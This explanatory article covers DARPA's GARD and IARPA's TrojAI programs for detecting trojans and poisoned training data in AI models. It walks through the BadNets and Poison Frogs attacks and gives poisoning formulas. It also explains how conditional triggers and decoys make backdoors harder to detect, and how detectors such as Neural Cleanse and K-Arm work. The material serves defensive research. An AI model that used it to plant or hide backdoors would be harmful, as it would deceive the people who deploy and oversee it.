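# Government research programs on detecting trojans and poisoned inputs in AI models

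## Hidden triggers in trained models: the problem as it stood in 2019

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in an artificial intelligence (AI) model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. Academic researchers demonstrated the attack on neural networks in 2017, and two years later two American government agencies began paying for defences. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), opened a program in February on defending models against deception. Later that year the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a narrower program, TrojAI, to detect trojans in finished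 models.

The standard example of a hidden trigger involves a stop sign. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which invited research teams to apply to IARPA's program, describes a network that learns to tell traffic signs apart for a self-driving car. An adversary slips a few images of stop signs with yellow squares on them into the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". Once the network is installed in the car, anyone can make the car run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

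### How one network comes to hold two behaviours

A neural network that classifies images does arithmetic on pixel values to produce a score for each class. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, determine the scores. Training starts from weights that classify badly and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the total error on a set of labelled examples. The weights end up encoding whatever rule fits those examples, without anyone having written a rule for, say, stop signs.

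Now suppose that some of the examples are stop signs with a yellow square and the wrong label. Training then lowers the sum of two quantities:

error on ordinary signs with their true labels + error on stop signs with a square and the label "speed limit"

Training minimises the total error over the ordinary and doctored pictures together. The model would make errors on the doctored pictures if it ignored the square, and on the ordinary ones if it classified every stop sign as a speed limit sign. It therefore has to learn to recognise stop signs as before, but classify them as speed limit signs when the square is present.

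*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack for image classifiers, describes a backdoored model as two networks side by side, one classifying the image and the other looking for the trigger, with a final layer that chooses between them. An attacker who must deliver the architecture a customer ordered cannot add a second network, so the open question was whether the weights of one standard network could do both jobs.

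The three researchers worked with 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto training images of stop signs and changed the labels. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered images. A small picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better as a trigger than the square. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

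It was not entirely clear how much doctored data an attacker needed. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues reported success when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, a share that would be hard to hide from anyone who inspected the data. Other work from the same year succeeded with about 50 examples.

Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign networks, in the last layer that extracts visual features, that became active only when the trigger was present. This was encouraging for anyone hoping to build a detector because it showed that a trojan has a measurable effect inside the model. But they found those neurons by comparing triggered images with clean ones, and a defender who already has triggered images has little need for a detector.

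### Why accuracy tests miss it

A customer who receives a trained model normally tests it on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed figure. Because the validation set contains only ordinary signs without a yellow square, the test never triggers the planted behaviour, and a network with 89.3% accuracy passes the same check as one with 90.0%.

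Attackers choose triggers with this in mind. IARPA's *TrojAI*, a summary of the program, explains that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or else something that occurs naturally but only at moments when the adversary wants the failure. Its example is a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues and that a trojan causes to label anyone with a certain military patch a civilian. Even if one test image in a thousand happened to contain the trigger, the trojan could cost at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, which is well within the noise. Nor can the customer simply test more. As Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, pointed out, nobody can test a network exhaustively, and correct answers on the images at hand guarantee nothing about the rest. (*Neural Cleanse* was also an early and influential detector; its method belongs with the image-classifier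 tests of 2020.)

The average accuracy in the traffic-sign results hides a drop on one class. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the network with the yellow-square trojan, and to 76.3% in the one with the bomb. A customer might have noticed the drop by comparing the model with a cleanly trained version, but without that comparison it would look like an ordinary weakness, since many clean classifiers are slightly weak on some class.

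### Poisoned data, trojans and adversarial examples

Discussions of this subject often confuse data poisoning, trojans and adversarial examples. Data poisoning means altering the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A trojan is a property of the finished model. An adversarial example is an input changed to make a model err when nobody has tampered with the model itself. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, compared adversarial examples to optical illusions and said that trojans arise earlier, while the system is still learning (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*).

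Poisoning is the usual way to make a trojan. The yellow-square attack uses dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered examples have wrong labels. Two early papers show how poisoning and trojans can each occur without the other.

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) planted a trojan without access to the original training data. They started with a publicly available face-recognition network and chose a region of the image for the trigger. They then picked an internal neuron that responded strongly to pixels in that region and tuned the pixels until the neuron's value rose sharply. To replace the missing photographs, they adjusted an average face for each person the network could name until the network gave that name with high confidence. Finally, they retrained the later layers on these synthetic faces, using each face once unaltered with its own name and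 once with the trigger and the name of the person they wanted to impersonate. The attack took minutes to hours. Across five networks, for tasks from speech recognition to driving, the trojaned versions made 2.35% more test errors on average than the originals. Developers therefore could not prevent trojaned copies of their models from circulating just by protecting the training data.

The opposite case, poisoning with no trojan, comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attack is clean-label, meaning that the altered training images keep correct labels. The attacker picks one target photograph that the model should get wrong, say of a fish, and a base photograph from another class, say of a dog. With f(x) standing for the values in the network's last internal layer when the input is x, the attacker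 looks for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(target)‖² + β‖x − base‖²

The first term brings the image close to the fish in the network's internal values. The second term keeps it looking like the dog, so an honest reviewer labels it "dog". Retraining then moves the class boundary to put the altered image on the dog side, and the nearby fish ends up on that side too.

One such image was enough in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy, which started at 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average. That perfect record owes something to an easy setting. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images, and when they retrained a whole network they needed about 50 doctored images for success rates of up to 60%. Still, the paper disposed of the idea that checking labels is protection enough. And since the attacker never alters the fish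 photograph, there is no trigger, and a detector that searches for triggers has nothing to find. (Other researchers had by then used correctly labelled images to plant true trojans as well.)

Trojans are harder to distinguish from adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues separated the two by saying that an adversarial change works only on the image it was computed for, whereas a trigger works on any image. That distinction was already too simple, because some adversarial examples behave just as triggers do, except that nobody planted them in the model. The U.S. Army Research Office acknowledged that adversarial examples can be large, can survive changes of viewing angle, and can push inputs from every class into the same wrong class.

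This is a serious difficulty for a detector, because the difference lies in the model's history and the detector can examine only the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, describes another source of confusion, which is that a badly trained network can consistently misclassify some kind of input. Such errors caused false alarms throughout the program. In 2019 the U.S. Army Research Office hoped, based on some early evidence, that deliberate trojans would turn out to be more precise than accidental flaws and so distinguishable from them.

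### The buyer's problem

The U.S. Army Research Office judged that protecting the training data and guarding the finished model against later changes would not be enough to prevent trojans. Training sets had grown to around a billion items, many of them crowdsourced, which was too much to clean or monitor. The organisation that uses a model is also often not the one that trained it. It may buy the model from a contractor or download it from a public repository, and the supplier may be, in the announcement's words, "malicious, compromised or incompetent". Someone may also alter the model in storage or on its way to the user.

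Public model repositories had weak safeguards against tampering in 2017. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of ready-made image networks, which listed 39 models. Its index was a wiki that an attacker could edit. Twenty-two of the linked model pages gave no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that a file arrived unaltered. One popular model's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. The researchers recommended digital signatures, which would help against tampering in transit. However, a signature establishes who sent a file, not whether the model is clean, so a dishonest trainer could still sign a trojaned model.

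Buyers also adapt downloaded models through further training, a practice known as transfer learning, which does not necessarily remove a trojan. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a trojaned US sign classifier on clean pictures of Swedish signs, and the trojan survived in a weakened form. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly above the 72.7% of an equivalent network without a trojan. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. The attacker could strengthen the trojan beforehand by multiplying the weights leading into the trigger-detecting neurons by 20. This reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1% but also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by several points.

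Liu and colleagues said in their 2018 conference slides that people who use shared models had no mechanism for validating them. TrojAI took on this problem, in which a user has a complete model and wants to know whether it is safe to deploy. The user can read the weights, run the model and perhaps try a few clean examples, but has no training data, no sample of the trigger and no trustworthy copy for comparison. Several of the defences that academics had published by then could not be used in this situation, because some looked for suspicious clusters in the training set and another examined an input that already contained the trigger.

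In 2019 the agencies were acting on a forecast, since nobody had caught a hostile power planting triggers in a deployed model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were still not being seen in the wild and that most known cases were academic demonstrations. Because a good trojan is designed to be hard to notice, the lack of observed attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for most crimes. But it does mean that every detector in the program was developed on trojans built by researchers rather than attackers.

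### Measuring the attack and the detector

Attack success rate (ASR) describes the trojan. It is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the output the attacker intended:

ASR = triggered inputs that give the attacker's output ÷ all triggered inputs

The attack success rate for stop signs with yellow squares was 90.3%. This figure should be compared with results from a network without a trojan, because a sticker can confuse that network too. In the traffic-sign experiments, the yellow square alone lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%.

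ROC-AUC, which became TrojAI's main metric, measures how well a detector separates trojaned models from clean ones. The detector gives each model a score, with higher meaning more suspicious, and the user flags every model above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more trojaned models but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

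On a small set one can work it out by counting pairs. Say a detector gives three trojaned models the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean model:

| | Clean, 0.6 | Clean, 0.3 | Clean, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned, 0.9 | correct | correct | correct |
| Trojaned, 0.7 | correct | correct | correct |
| Trojaned, 0.4 | wrong | correct | correct |

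The detector ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six would leave it unchanged, although a user who flags everything above 0.5 would then flag nothing. The AUC also does not depend on how common trojans are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a repository of 1,000 models, 20 of them trojaned, it would flag 18 trojaned models and 98 clean ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false.

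## 2019 to 2020: How IARPA's TrojAI program set up blind tests of detectors

IARPA released a draft plan for TrojAI in December 2018, according to FedTech's *Intelligence Community Searches for Ways to Protect AI from Tampering* (2019), and presented the program to possible applicants on 26 February 2019. The U.S. Army Research Office and IARPA issued the formal call for proposals on 2 May, and work officially began in 2020. The agencies had planned for one year plus an optional second. In 2022, IARPA instead added a second phase that covered more kinds of models and asked teams to remove trojans as well as detect them. The research teams finished in December 2024, according to SIGNAL's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, an interview with the program manager, Kristopher Reese.

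The research teams contracted to build detectors were known as performers. Their leaders were the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, the non-profit institute SRI International and the contractor Peraton. Peraton Labs, then called Perspecta Labs, announced its award in September 2020. Most of the leaders brought in university groups. ARM worked with Tim Oates of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. UMBC's *Prof. Tim Oates Receives IARPA Contract under TrojAI Program* says his job was to examine trained networks without their training data. In the second phase, SRI's partners were Boston University and Stony Brook, according to Boston University's *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2* (2022).

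Other organisations made the test models and ran the tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, operated the test machine and the leaderboard. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories also built datasets and analysed results.

The call for proposals gave no dollar budget. The U.S. Army Research Office expected the program to support 8 to 10 senior researchers at a fifth of their time (about two full-time positions in total), plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. The office also wanted the awardees to work as a single team, with weekly calls, public code and a shared chat workspace whose records would become public afterwards. However, the leaderboard ranked the teams separately, and Reese and colleagues later wrote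 of the program's "competitive rounds".

### Why the program examined finished models

TrojAI focused on finished models and, apart from some limited exploration, did not search datasets for poisoned examples. One reason, FedScoop reported, was that IARPA had already judged the training data too vast to clean when it issued the draft. Buyers also often cannot see that data. Reese and colleagues add that inspecting models can teach researchers something about how networks work internally. Inspecting a finished model is harder in one respect, because the model, unlike a poisoned dataset, comes with no example of the trigger.

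The U.S. Army Research Office also ruled out several shortcuts. A detector could not read training logs, compare the model with a trusted copy, or show a person an explanation and ask for a verdict. It could not try every possible trigger on an input and watch for a change, and the evaluators intended to make the range of triggers too large for that. It also could not rely on knowing how the attacker had inserted the trojan. Inventing new attacks was out of scope, but the evaluators could use any attack that others published.

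### The original targets

For each model, a detector had to state a probability between 0 and 1 that the model contained a trojan. The U.S. Army Research Office chose to grade these statements by cross-entropy, also known as the log score. If the detector states a probability p, the cost is

−ln(p) when the model has a trojan

−ln(1 − p) when the model is clean

and the detector's score is its average cost over all the models, so lower is better. A stated 0.9 costs 0.105 if the model does have a trojan and 2.30 if it is clean. Raising the statement to 0.99 cuts the cost of being right to 0.01 but doubles the cost of being wrong, to 4.61. A detector that states 1.0 for a clean model gets an infinite score. Always answering 0.5 costs 0.693 per model whatever the truth is.

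The target for each stage was halfway between the score for guessing and a perfect score of 0. When half of the models had trojans, guessing scored 0.693, so the target was 0.347, which a detector would reach by giving the right answer a probability of 71% every time. When only 2% of the models had trojans, giving every model a 2% probability of having one would score 0.098, so the target was 0.049.

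The call for proposals sketched six possible stages. In the first, performers would get 1,000 labelled models to study and be tested on 100 hidden ones, half of them trojaned. Each model would sort images into five classes and come with 100 clean images per class. Later stages would make trojans rare, reduce the clean images to one or two per class, or provide only three models to study, all clean. The last two stages would move to audio and text. Each new stage would begin once performers had met the previous stage's target.

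The program did not follow this sketch closely. It never ran an audio round, but it added simulated agents and malware classifiers. Trojans also seem never to have become rare. About half of all the models had one, and *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), in which outside researchers used the TrojAI data, gives almost half for each set. This matters because somebody screening a public repository would presumably face something closer to the 2% case, where even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

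### One submission, step by step

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own task, set of models and leaderboard. Performers submitted their detectors to the evaluator, who scored them on its own machine using models the performers never saw. Evaluators call this a sequestered test.

A team first develops its detector on its own computers, using the models NIST has published for the round. It then packs the detector and all the software it needs into a container, a single file that should run the same way on any machine. NIST supplied a template and chose a container format, Singularity, that does not need administrator rights. The team puts the round in the file name, uploads the file to Google Drive and shares it with NIST's account.

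NIST's security policy forbids incoming connections to the test machine, so a control program on the machine checks for new submissions about every ten minutes and downloads them. It copies each container to a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated inside the real one, with ten processor cores, 128 GB of memory and one graphics processor. The internet connection is off while the detector runs. These precautions protect the hidden models and also NIST itself, because its staff do not inspect the code they run. Each team must name a contact at its institution in case a container behaves unexpectedly.

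The detector examines the hidden models and gives each one a probability that it contains a trojan. Under the original rules, it had to assess each model without using anything it had learned from the previous ones, and it had to finish the whole set within 24 hours. That allows about 15 minutes per model for a set of 100, but only a minute and a half for a set of 1,000, so a slow, thorough search could fail just by running out of time.

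When the run ends, the control program collects the answers, calculates the scores and updates a public web page. Only the submitting team receives the logs. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, lists the cross-entropy with its 95% confidence interval, the ROC-AUC and the running time among the published figures. NIST warns there that a score measures performance on one dataset, not the general quality of a detector.

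Blind testing was harder for the performers because research code usually runs with its author watching, and theirs had to run unattended on a machine they could not log in to. NIST set up a separate server with a few public models so that teams could find crashes quickly. To get an official score, teams also had to submit a container that could retrain its detector on a new set of similar models, so that the detector would remain usable after the round. Reese and colleagues decided against sending the hidden models to the teams because people could then have studied the models by hand, and the aim was an automatic tool.

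Anyone could enter the tests, and in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), IARPA invited outside researchers to try their own methods. Reese and colleagues admit that participation was lower than they had hoped, though researchers elsewhere used the published models.

### Training, test and holdout models

The evaluators divided the models in a typical round into three sets. They published the training set, with labels showing which models had trojans, and kept the test set on NIST's machine for scoring submissions. They also withheld a holdout set to check whether the test scores could be trusted.

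A holdout set is necessary because a hidden test still leaks information through its scores. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours. A team that changes a setting, sees its score improve and keeps the change is slowly fitting its detector to the test models without ever seeing them. Reese and colleagues compare this to "manual gradient ascent", a reference to the step-by-step adjustment by which networks learn. The leaderboard's main table made the problem worse by showing each team's best submission, whose score partly reflects luck. A detector that has overfitted should do worse on the holdout models than on the test models. The question-answering round of 2023 and all the rounds on large language models had no holdout set.

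TrojAI deliberately reduced the number of training models it gave performers over time, though the decline was uneven. Performers had 1,000 in June 2020. A text round in March 2021 had 1,656, but the next one, a month later, had only 48, with a test set of 480. The language-model rounds of 2024 had 12, 11 and 2, while one malware round that year still had 384.

With 1,000 labelled models, a team can treat detection as an ordinary machine-learning problem, using the models themselves as training examples. It measures some properties of each model and trains a classifier to separate the trojaned from the clean. This can work very well on the test set, because the same people made those models in the same way, but fail on anything else. With only one clean and one trojaned model, the team has almost nothing to learn from. It needs a method that already works, and can use the pair only to adjust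 that method to the kind of model being tested. Reese and colleagues wanted to push performers towards such general methods. They also considered the shortage realistic, because someone buying a model will rarely have hundreds of labelled examples of it. Cost probably mattered too for the language models, which were by far the most expensive to make.

### The test models

Over the whole program, the evaluators produced 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them trojaned. The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and take up 3,258.6 GB in total. The table shows the total number of models in each round across the training, test and holdout sets.

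| Task | Rounds (number of models) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Jun 2020 (1,200), Aug 2020 (1,392), Dec 2020 (1,584), Feb 2021 (1,583), Sep 2022 (720), Jun 2024* (311) | 6,790 |
| Text | Sentiment: Mar 2021 (2,664), Apr 2021 (1,008). Named entities: May 2021 (960). Question answering: Sep 2021 (840), Aug 2023 (360). Summaries: Jan 2022 (1,050) | 6,882 |
| Object detection | Aug 2022 (432), Feb 2023 (486) | 918 |
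| Simulated agents | Jul 2023 (714), Aug 2023 (814), Sep 2024 (144), Oct 2024 (240) | 1,912 |
| Cybersecurity | PDF files: Dec 2022 (360). Android apps: Nov 2023 (360). Network traffic: Feb 2024 (144), Mar 2024 (480). Windows programs: Aug 2024 (1,044). Git: Dec 2024 (180) | 2,568 |
| Large language models | Apr 2024 (24), Oct 2024 (147), Oct 2024* (23) | 194 |

*Rounds on removing trojans; the others are on detecting them.

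Most of the collection consists of image and text models that predate large language models. Large language models make up 1% of it by number and a quarter by storage, so there is little evidence about them. The April 2024 round had a test set of 12 models. If half of those were trojaned, a detector's ROC-AUC would be calculated from only 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and ranking a single pair in the wrong order would change it by almost 0.03.

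The evaluators also trained 28,235 models that they did not use in the rounds, more than half of them for the text round of March 2021. NIST released these in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), warning that they "should not be considered high quality". Some were spares, while others fell short of the required accuracy or had trojans that did not work often enough.

Leaving such models out helped limit the false alarms that badly trained networks cause. The evaluators also made the models as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. But the selection meant that performers practised on unusually clear-cut cases. Reese told SIGNAL that the trojans in some of the test models worked 90–95% of the time. A real buyer would also come across mediocre clean models and unreliable trojans, which should both be harder to classify.

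### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

Evaluators can make hundreds of test models either by training each one from random weights or by fine-tuning one pretrained model many times on different data, with and without a trigger. The choice affects how difficult the test is for each detector.

Suppose a weight in the pretrained source model is 0.500. After fine-tuning on clean data it might be 0.502, and after fine-tuning on poisoned data 0.509. Anyone who has the source model can subtract 0.500 from each and see that the weight moved further in the poisoned copy. Two models trained from scratch have no source model to subtract, and the same weight might be −0.31 in one and 0.74 in the other for reasons unrelated to trojans.

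Fine-tuned test models therefore give an advantage to weight analysis, which looks for trojans in the statistics of a model's parameters without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would activate a trojan. It depends on how the model responds to inputs, so a source model helps it less. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch.

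They trained models from scratch wherever they could, to make the problem "more challenging and realistic". Training from scratch clearly makes the problem more challenging, at least for weight analysis, but the claim that it makes it more realistic is more doubtful. One threat they had in mind was an attacker who downloads a model from the public repository Hugging Face, fine-tunes it to insert a trojan and uploads it again under a similar name. The victim then has a fine-tuned version of a publicly available model, and a defender who can identify the original and trusts it may as well use it.

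Training from scratch soon became too expensive for some tasks. The object-detection rounds were among the first to use pretrained models, and every large language model in the program was a fine-tuned one. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tested a form of weight analysis on six of the later rounds. It notes that the image and text models in those rounds all started from standard pretrained models, while the simulated agents started from random weights. So a good result for weight analysis in a later image or text round partly reflects how the evaluators made the models.

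### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

Cross-entropy was an awkward way to compare detectors. Early detectors often identified correctly which models had trojans, but the probabilities they assigned were too close to 0 or 1, and a few confident errors could ruin a detector's score.

Suppose a detector classifies 90 of 100 models correctly, with the same error rate on trojaned and clean ones, and always gives a trojan probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. Each correct answer has a loss of 0.01 and each mistake has a loss of 4.61, so the average is 0.47, which misses the original target of 0.347. Adding one line of code that replaces every 0.99 with 0.9 and every 0.01 with 0.1 lowers the average to 0.33. The detector then passes, although it flags exactly the same models as before.

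Performers quickly learned to clip their probabilities in this way. Reese and colleagues write that teams spent significant time calibrating their outputs, which meant adjusting the stated probabilities to match how often they were right. This calibration did not help detectors tell trojaned models from clean ones.

The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main metric for detection. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the detector in the example gets 0.90 with or without clipping. The change probably came in 2022 or later, because NIST's guide, which lists ten finished rounds up to early 2022, still describes ranking teams by cross-entropy. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* still reports cross-entropy alongside ROC-AUC.

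ROC-AUC is the fairer way to compare detection methods, but the calibration work had some value for buyers. A buyer often has a single model and nothing to rank it against. A suspicion score of 0.7 is then useful only if someone has worked out how often models with that score have a trojan, and performers had no reason to do that once ROC-AUC became the metric.

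## 2020 to 2021: Image classifiers and the search for the trigger

TrojAI's first four full rounds, from June 2020 to February 2021, used image classifiers. Images suited a new program because a network's output changes smoothly as the image's pixels change, so anyone who has the network can calculate how to adjust each pixel to make a given label more likely. Researchers already used such calculations to create adversarial examples, and performers could use them to look for triggers.

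### Invented signs on real streets

The evaluators needed thousands of accurate classifiers, so they had software generate the training pictures. It pasted an invented traffic sign onto a street photograph from a driving dataset such as Cityscapes or KITTI, and varied the weather, the viewing angle and the sign's position. Each model learned to tell apart a few of about 600 sign designs with more than 99% accuracy. For the trojaned half of the models, the software also added a trigger to some pictures and changed their labels.

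In the June 2020 round, each model distinguished five signs, and every trigger was a solid-coloured polygon with 3 to 12 sides, placed on the sign. According to NIST's dataset documentation, *image-classification-jun2020*, the polygons covered roughly 6% or 20% of the sign, and the evaluators poisoned roughly 10% or 50% of the pictures in the target class. Judging by eye from plots of detection scores, NIST found that the size of the polygon, the share of poisoned pictures and the choice between three network designs made little difference to how hard a trojan was to detect.

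Because of a software bug, two of the 100 hidden test models in the same round were labeled "poisoned" but contained no trigger. A perfect detector would have ranked both among the clean models, lowering its ROC-AUC from 1.0 to about 0.98.

The August 2020 round was considerably harder. Models now distinguished between 5 and 25 signs and came in more than 20 network designs, and the detector got only 10 or 20 clean pictures per class instead of 100. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* also describes a second type of trigger, one of five Instagram-style colour filters such as Nashville or Toaster. The filter altered the entire picture, which made it hard for detectors that looked for a compact patch to find.

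### Conditional triggers and decoys

The simplest trigger, which Reese and colleagues call a global trigger, makes the model give the attacker's label to a sign of any class. They contrast it with three conditional types. A class-conditional trigger works on only one class of sign, so a red triangle might make the model label a class 2 sign as class 3 but have no effect on a class 5 sign. A spatial trigger works only in a certain place, such as the lower left of the sign. A spectral trigger works only in a certain colour.

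The February 2021 round allowed two triggers per model, and an image round in September 2022 allowed four. The triggers could act on different classes or send one class to two different labels. For example, a red polygon could make the model label class 2 images as class 3, and a blue polygon could make it label them as class 4.

Networks have to be trained to learn conditions of this sort. If every training picture with a red triangle has the label "class 3", the easiest rule for a network to learn is that a red triangle means class 3, whatever sign it is on. The evaluators therefore added decoys. They put the triangle on signs of other classes and left those labels correct, and they included triggers that were wrong in some way and should do nothing. To fit these pictures, a network had to use both the sign and the trigger.

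Decoys made the trojans more precise and so harder to find. A scan that tried the right patch on the wrong class of sign would detect nothing unusual. Spatial triggers caused a further problem because their position varied with that of the sign in each picture.

### Training against adversarial examples

On 29 October 2020 the program closed the August round and opened the next one, which is dated December in NIST's dataset names. Kulp-McDowall (2020), a technical adviser to the program, wrote in *Round 3 is Now Live!* that one reason was "concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data". Detectors were flagging clean models because those models had trigger-like weaknesses of their own.

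The evaluators tried to remove the weaknesses by adversarial training. In this method, the training software calculates small pixel changes that would increase the network's error, then trains the network on the altered pictures with their correct labels. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the software altered 10% or 30% of the training batches and limited its changes to 4, 8 or 16 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values. The design was otherwise the same as in August. NIST describes the models of the February 2021 round as adversarially trained too.

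### Neural Cleanse: reconstructing a trigger

Most of the successful detectors in these rounds used trigger inversion, building on work by Wang and colleagues. Their paper, *Neural Cleanse*, starts from the idea that a trojan creates a shortcut. Making a clean network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign normally takes a large change to the picture. In a trojaned network, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the trigger. If triggers are small, the attacker's target label should take a much smaller change to reach than any other label.

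The method describes a possible trigger with two grids of numbers that cover the whole picture. The pattern P gives a colour for each pixel. The mask M gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the pattern shows. Applying the trigger to a picture x gives

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · P

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel has the value 200 and the pattern's value there is 40. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at 200, and a mask value of 1 replaces it with 40. A mask value of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. These intermediate values matter because they let the search enlarge, shrink or move the patch in small steps.

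For each label t, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

L(t, F(x′)) + α‖M‖₁

over all the clean pictures available. This is the form that Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) give in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*. F is the network. L is the cross-entropy for label t, which is low when the network confidently gives that label. ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels that the patch covers. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. With α at zero, the search could simply paint a whole speed-limit sign over every picture. With α too high, the mask would shrink to nothing and no label would change.

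The search starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern. It calculates how a small change in each of their values would affect the total, adjusts all the values slightly to lower the total, and repeats. In Shen and colleagues' version, a mask counts only if it makes the model assign label t to more than 99% of the pictures. The detector then repeats the search for every other label, producing one mask per label.

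The search finds a mask for every label, even in a clean network, so the detector has to check whether any mask is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues point out that the recovered patch may also look different from the real trigger, because the search looks for the smallest change that works and part of the trigger may be enough.

### Deciding which mask is too small

Suppose a network has five labels and the search returns masks of size 80, 75, 90, 85 and 12. The last mask looks suspiciously small, and Neural Cleanse uses medians to test whether it is an outlier.

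The median size is 80. The distances from it are 0, 5, 10, 5 and 68, and the median of those distances is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 7.41, which makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The anomaly index of a mask is its distance from the median size divided by this figure. For the mask of size 12, it is

|12 − 80| ÷ 7.41 ≈ 9.2

The threshold is 2, so the detector flags the label and reports the model as trojaned. The mask of size 90 has an index of about 1.3, and the detector would not flag it even if the index were above 2, because only unusually small masks are suspicious.

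The mean and standard deviation would not reveal the outlier here. The five sizes have a mean of 68.4 and a standard deviation of 32, so the mask of size 12 is only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. The outlier itself inflates the standard deviation, but it barely affects the medians.

The median test can wrongly flag a clean network when there are few labels. For example, if a clean network has masks of size 80, 79, 81, 80 and 76, the median distance from the median size is 1. The mask of size 76 then gets an anomaly index of 2.7, and the detector raises an alarm over a difference of four pixels. Shen and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed limit, calling a TrojAI model trojaned if its smallest mask had a size below 300.

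Neural Cleanse also depends on assumptions about the attacker. Wang and colleagues assumed that most labels would be free of trojans, since otherwise a small mask would not stand out. Their basic version assumed a global trigger. If a trojan makes the model mislabel only class 2 as class 3, no small patch will send every class to class 3, and the detector has to search each pair of classes separately.

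### K-Arm: choosing which label to search next

Searching every pair of labels is slow because a network with N labels needs N searches for global triggers and N × (N − 1) for class-conditional ones. The total is 25 searches for 5 labels and 529 for 23. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse could not finish a 23-label model within 15 hours, but the time limit for the August 2020 test set was equivalent to ten minutes per model.

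Wang and colleagues had suggested running every search for a few steps and continuing only with the labels whose masks were smallest. This works badly because mask size early in the search is an unreliable guide to the attacker's target label. Shen and colleagues sampled trojaned models from each round and found that after two rounds of search the target label had the smallest mask in only 60–70% of them. In one model, its mask remained larger than those of several other labels until the fifth round of search. Another detector, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), avoided searching all labels by looking for internal neurons that could push the network towards a wrong answer, but its ranking of neurons was also unreliable. In one June 2020 model, the neuron responsible for the trojan ranked 134th, and ABS followed up only the first ten.

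K-Arm, the detector that Shen and colleagues built at Purdue and Rutgers universities, keeps all the searches open and repeatedly decides which to continue. The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem in which a gambler facing many slot machines has to choose the next lever to pull based on what each has paid so far. Each label or pair of labels is one lever. After two rounds on all of them, K-Arm picks the search with the highest value of

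(reduction in mask size so far ÷ time spent) + 100,000 ÷ current mask size

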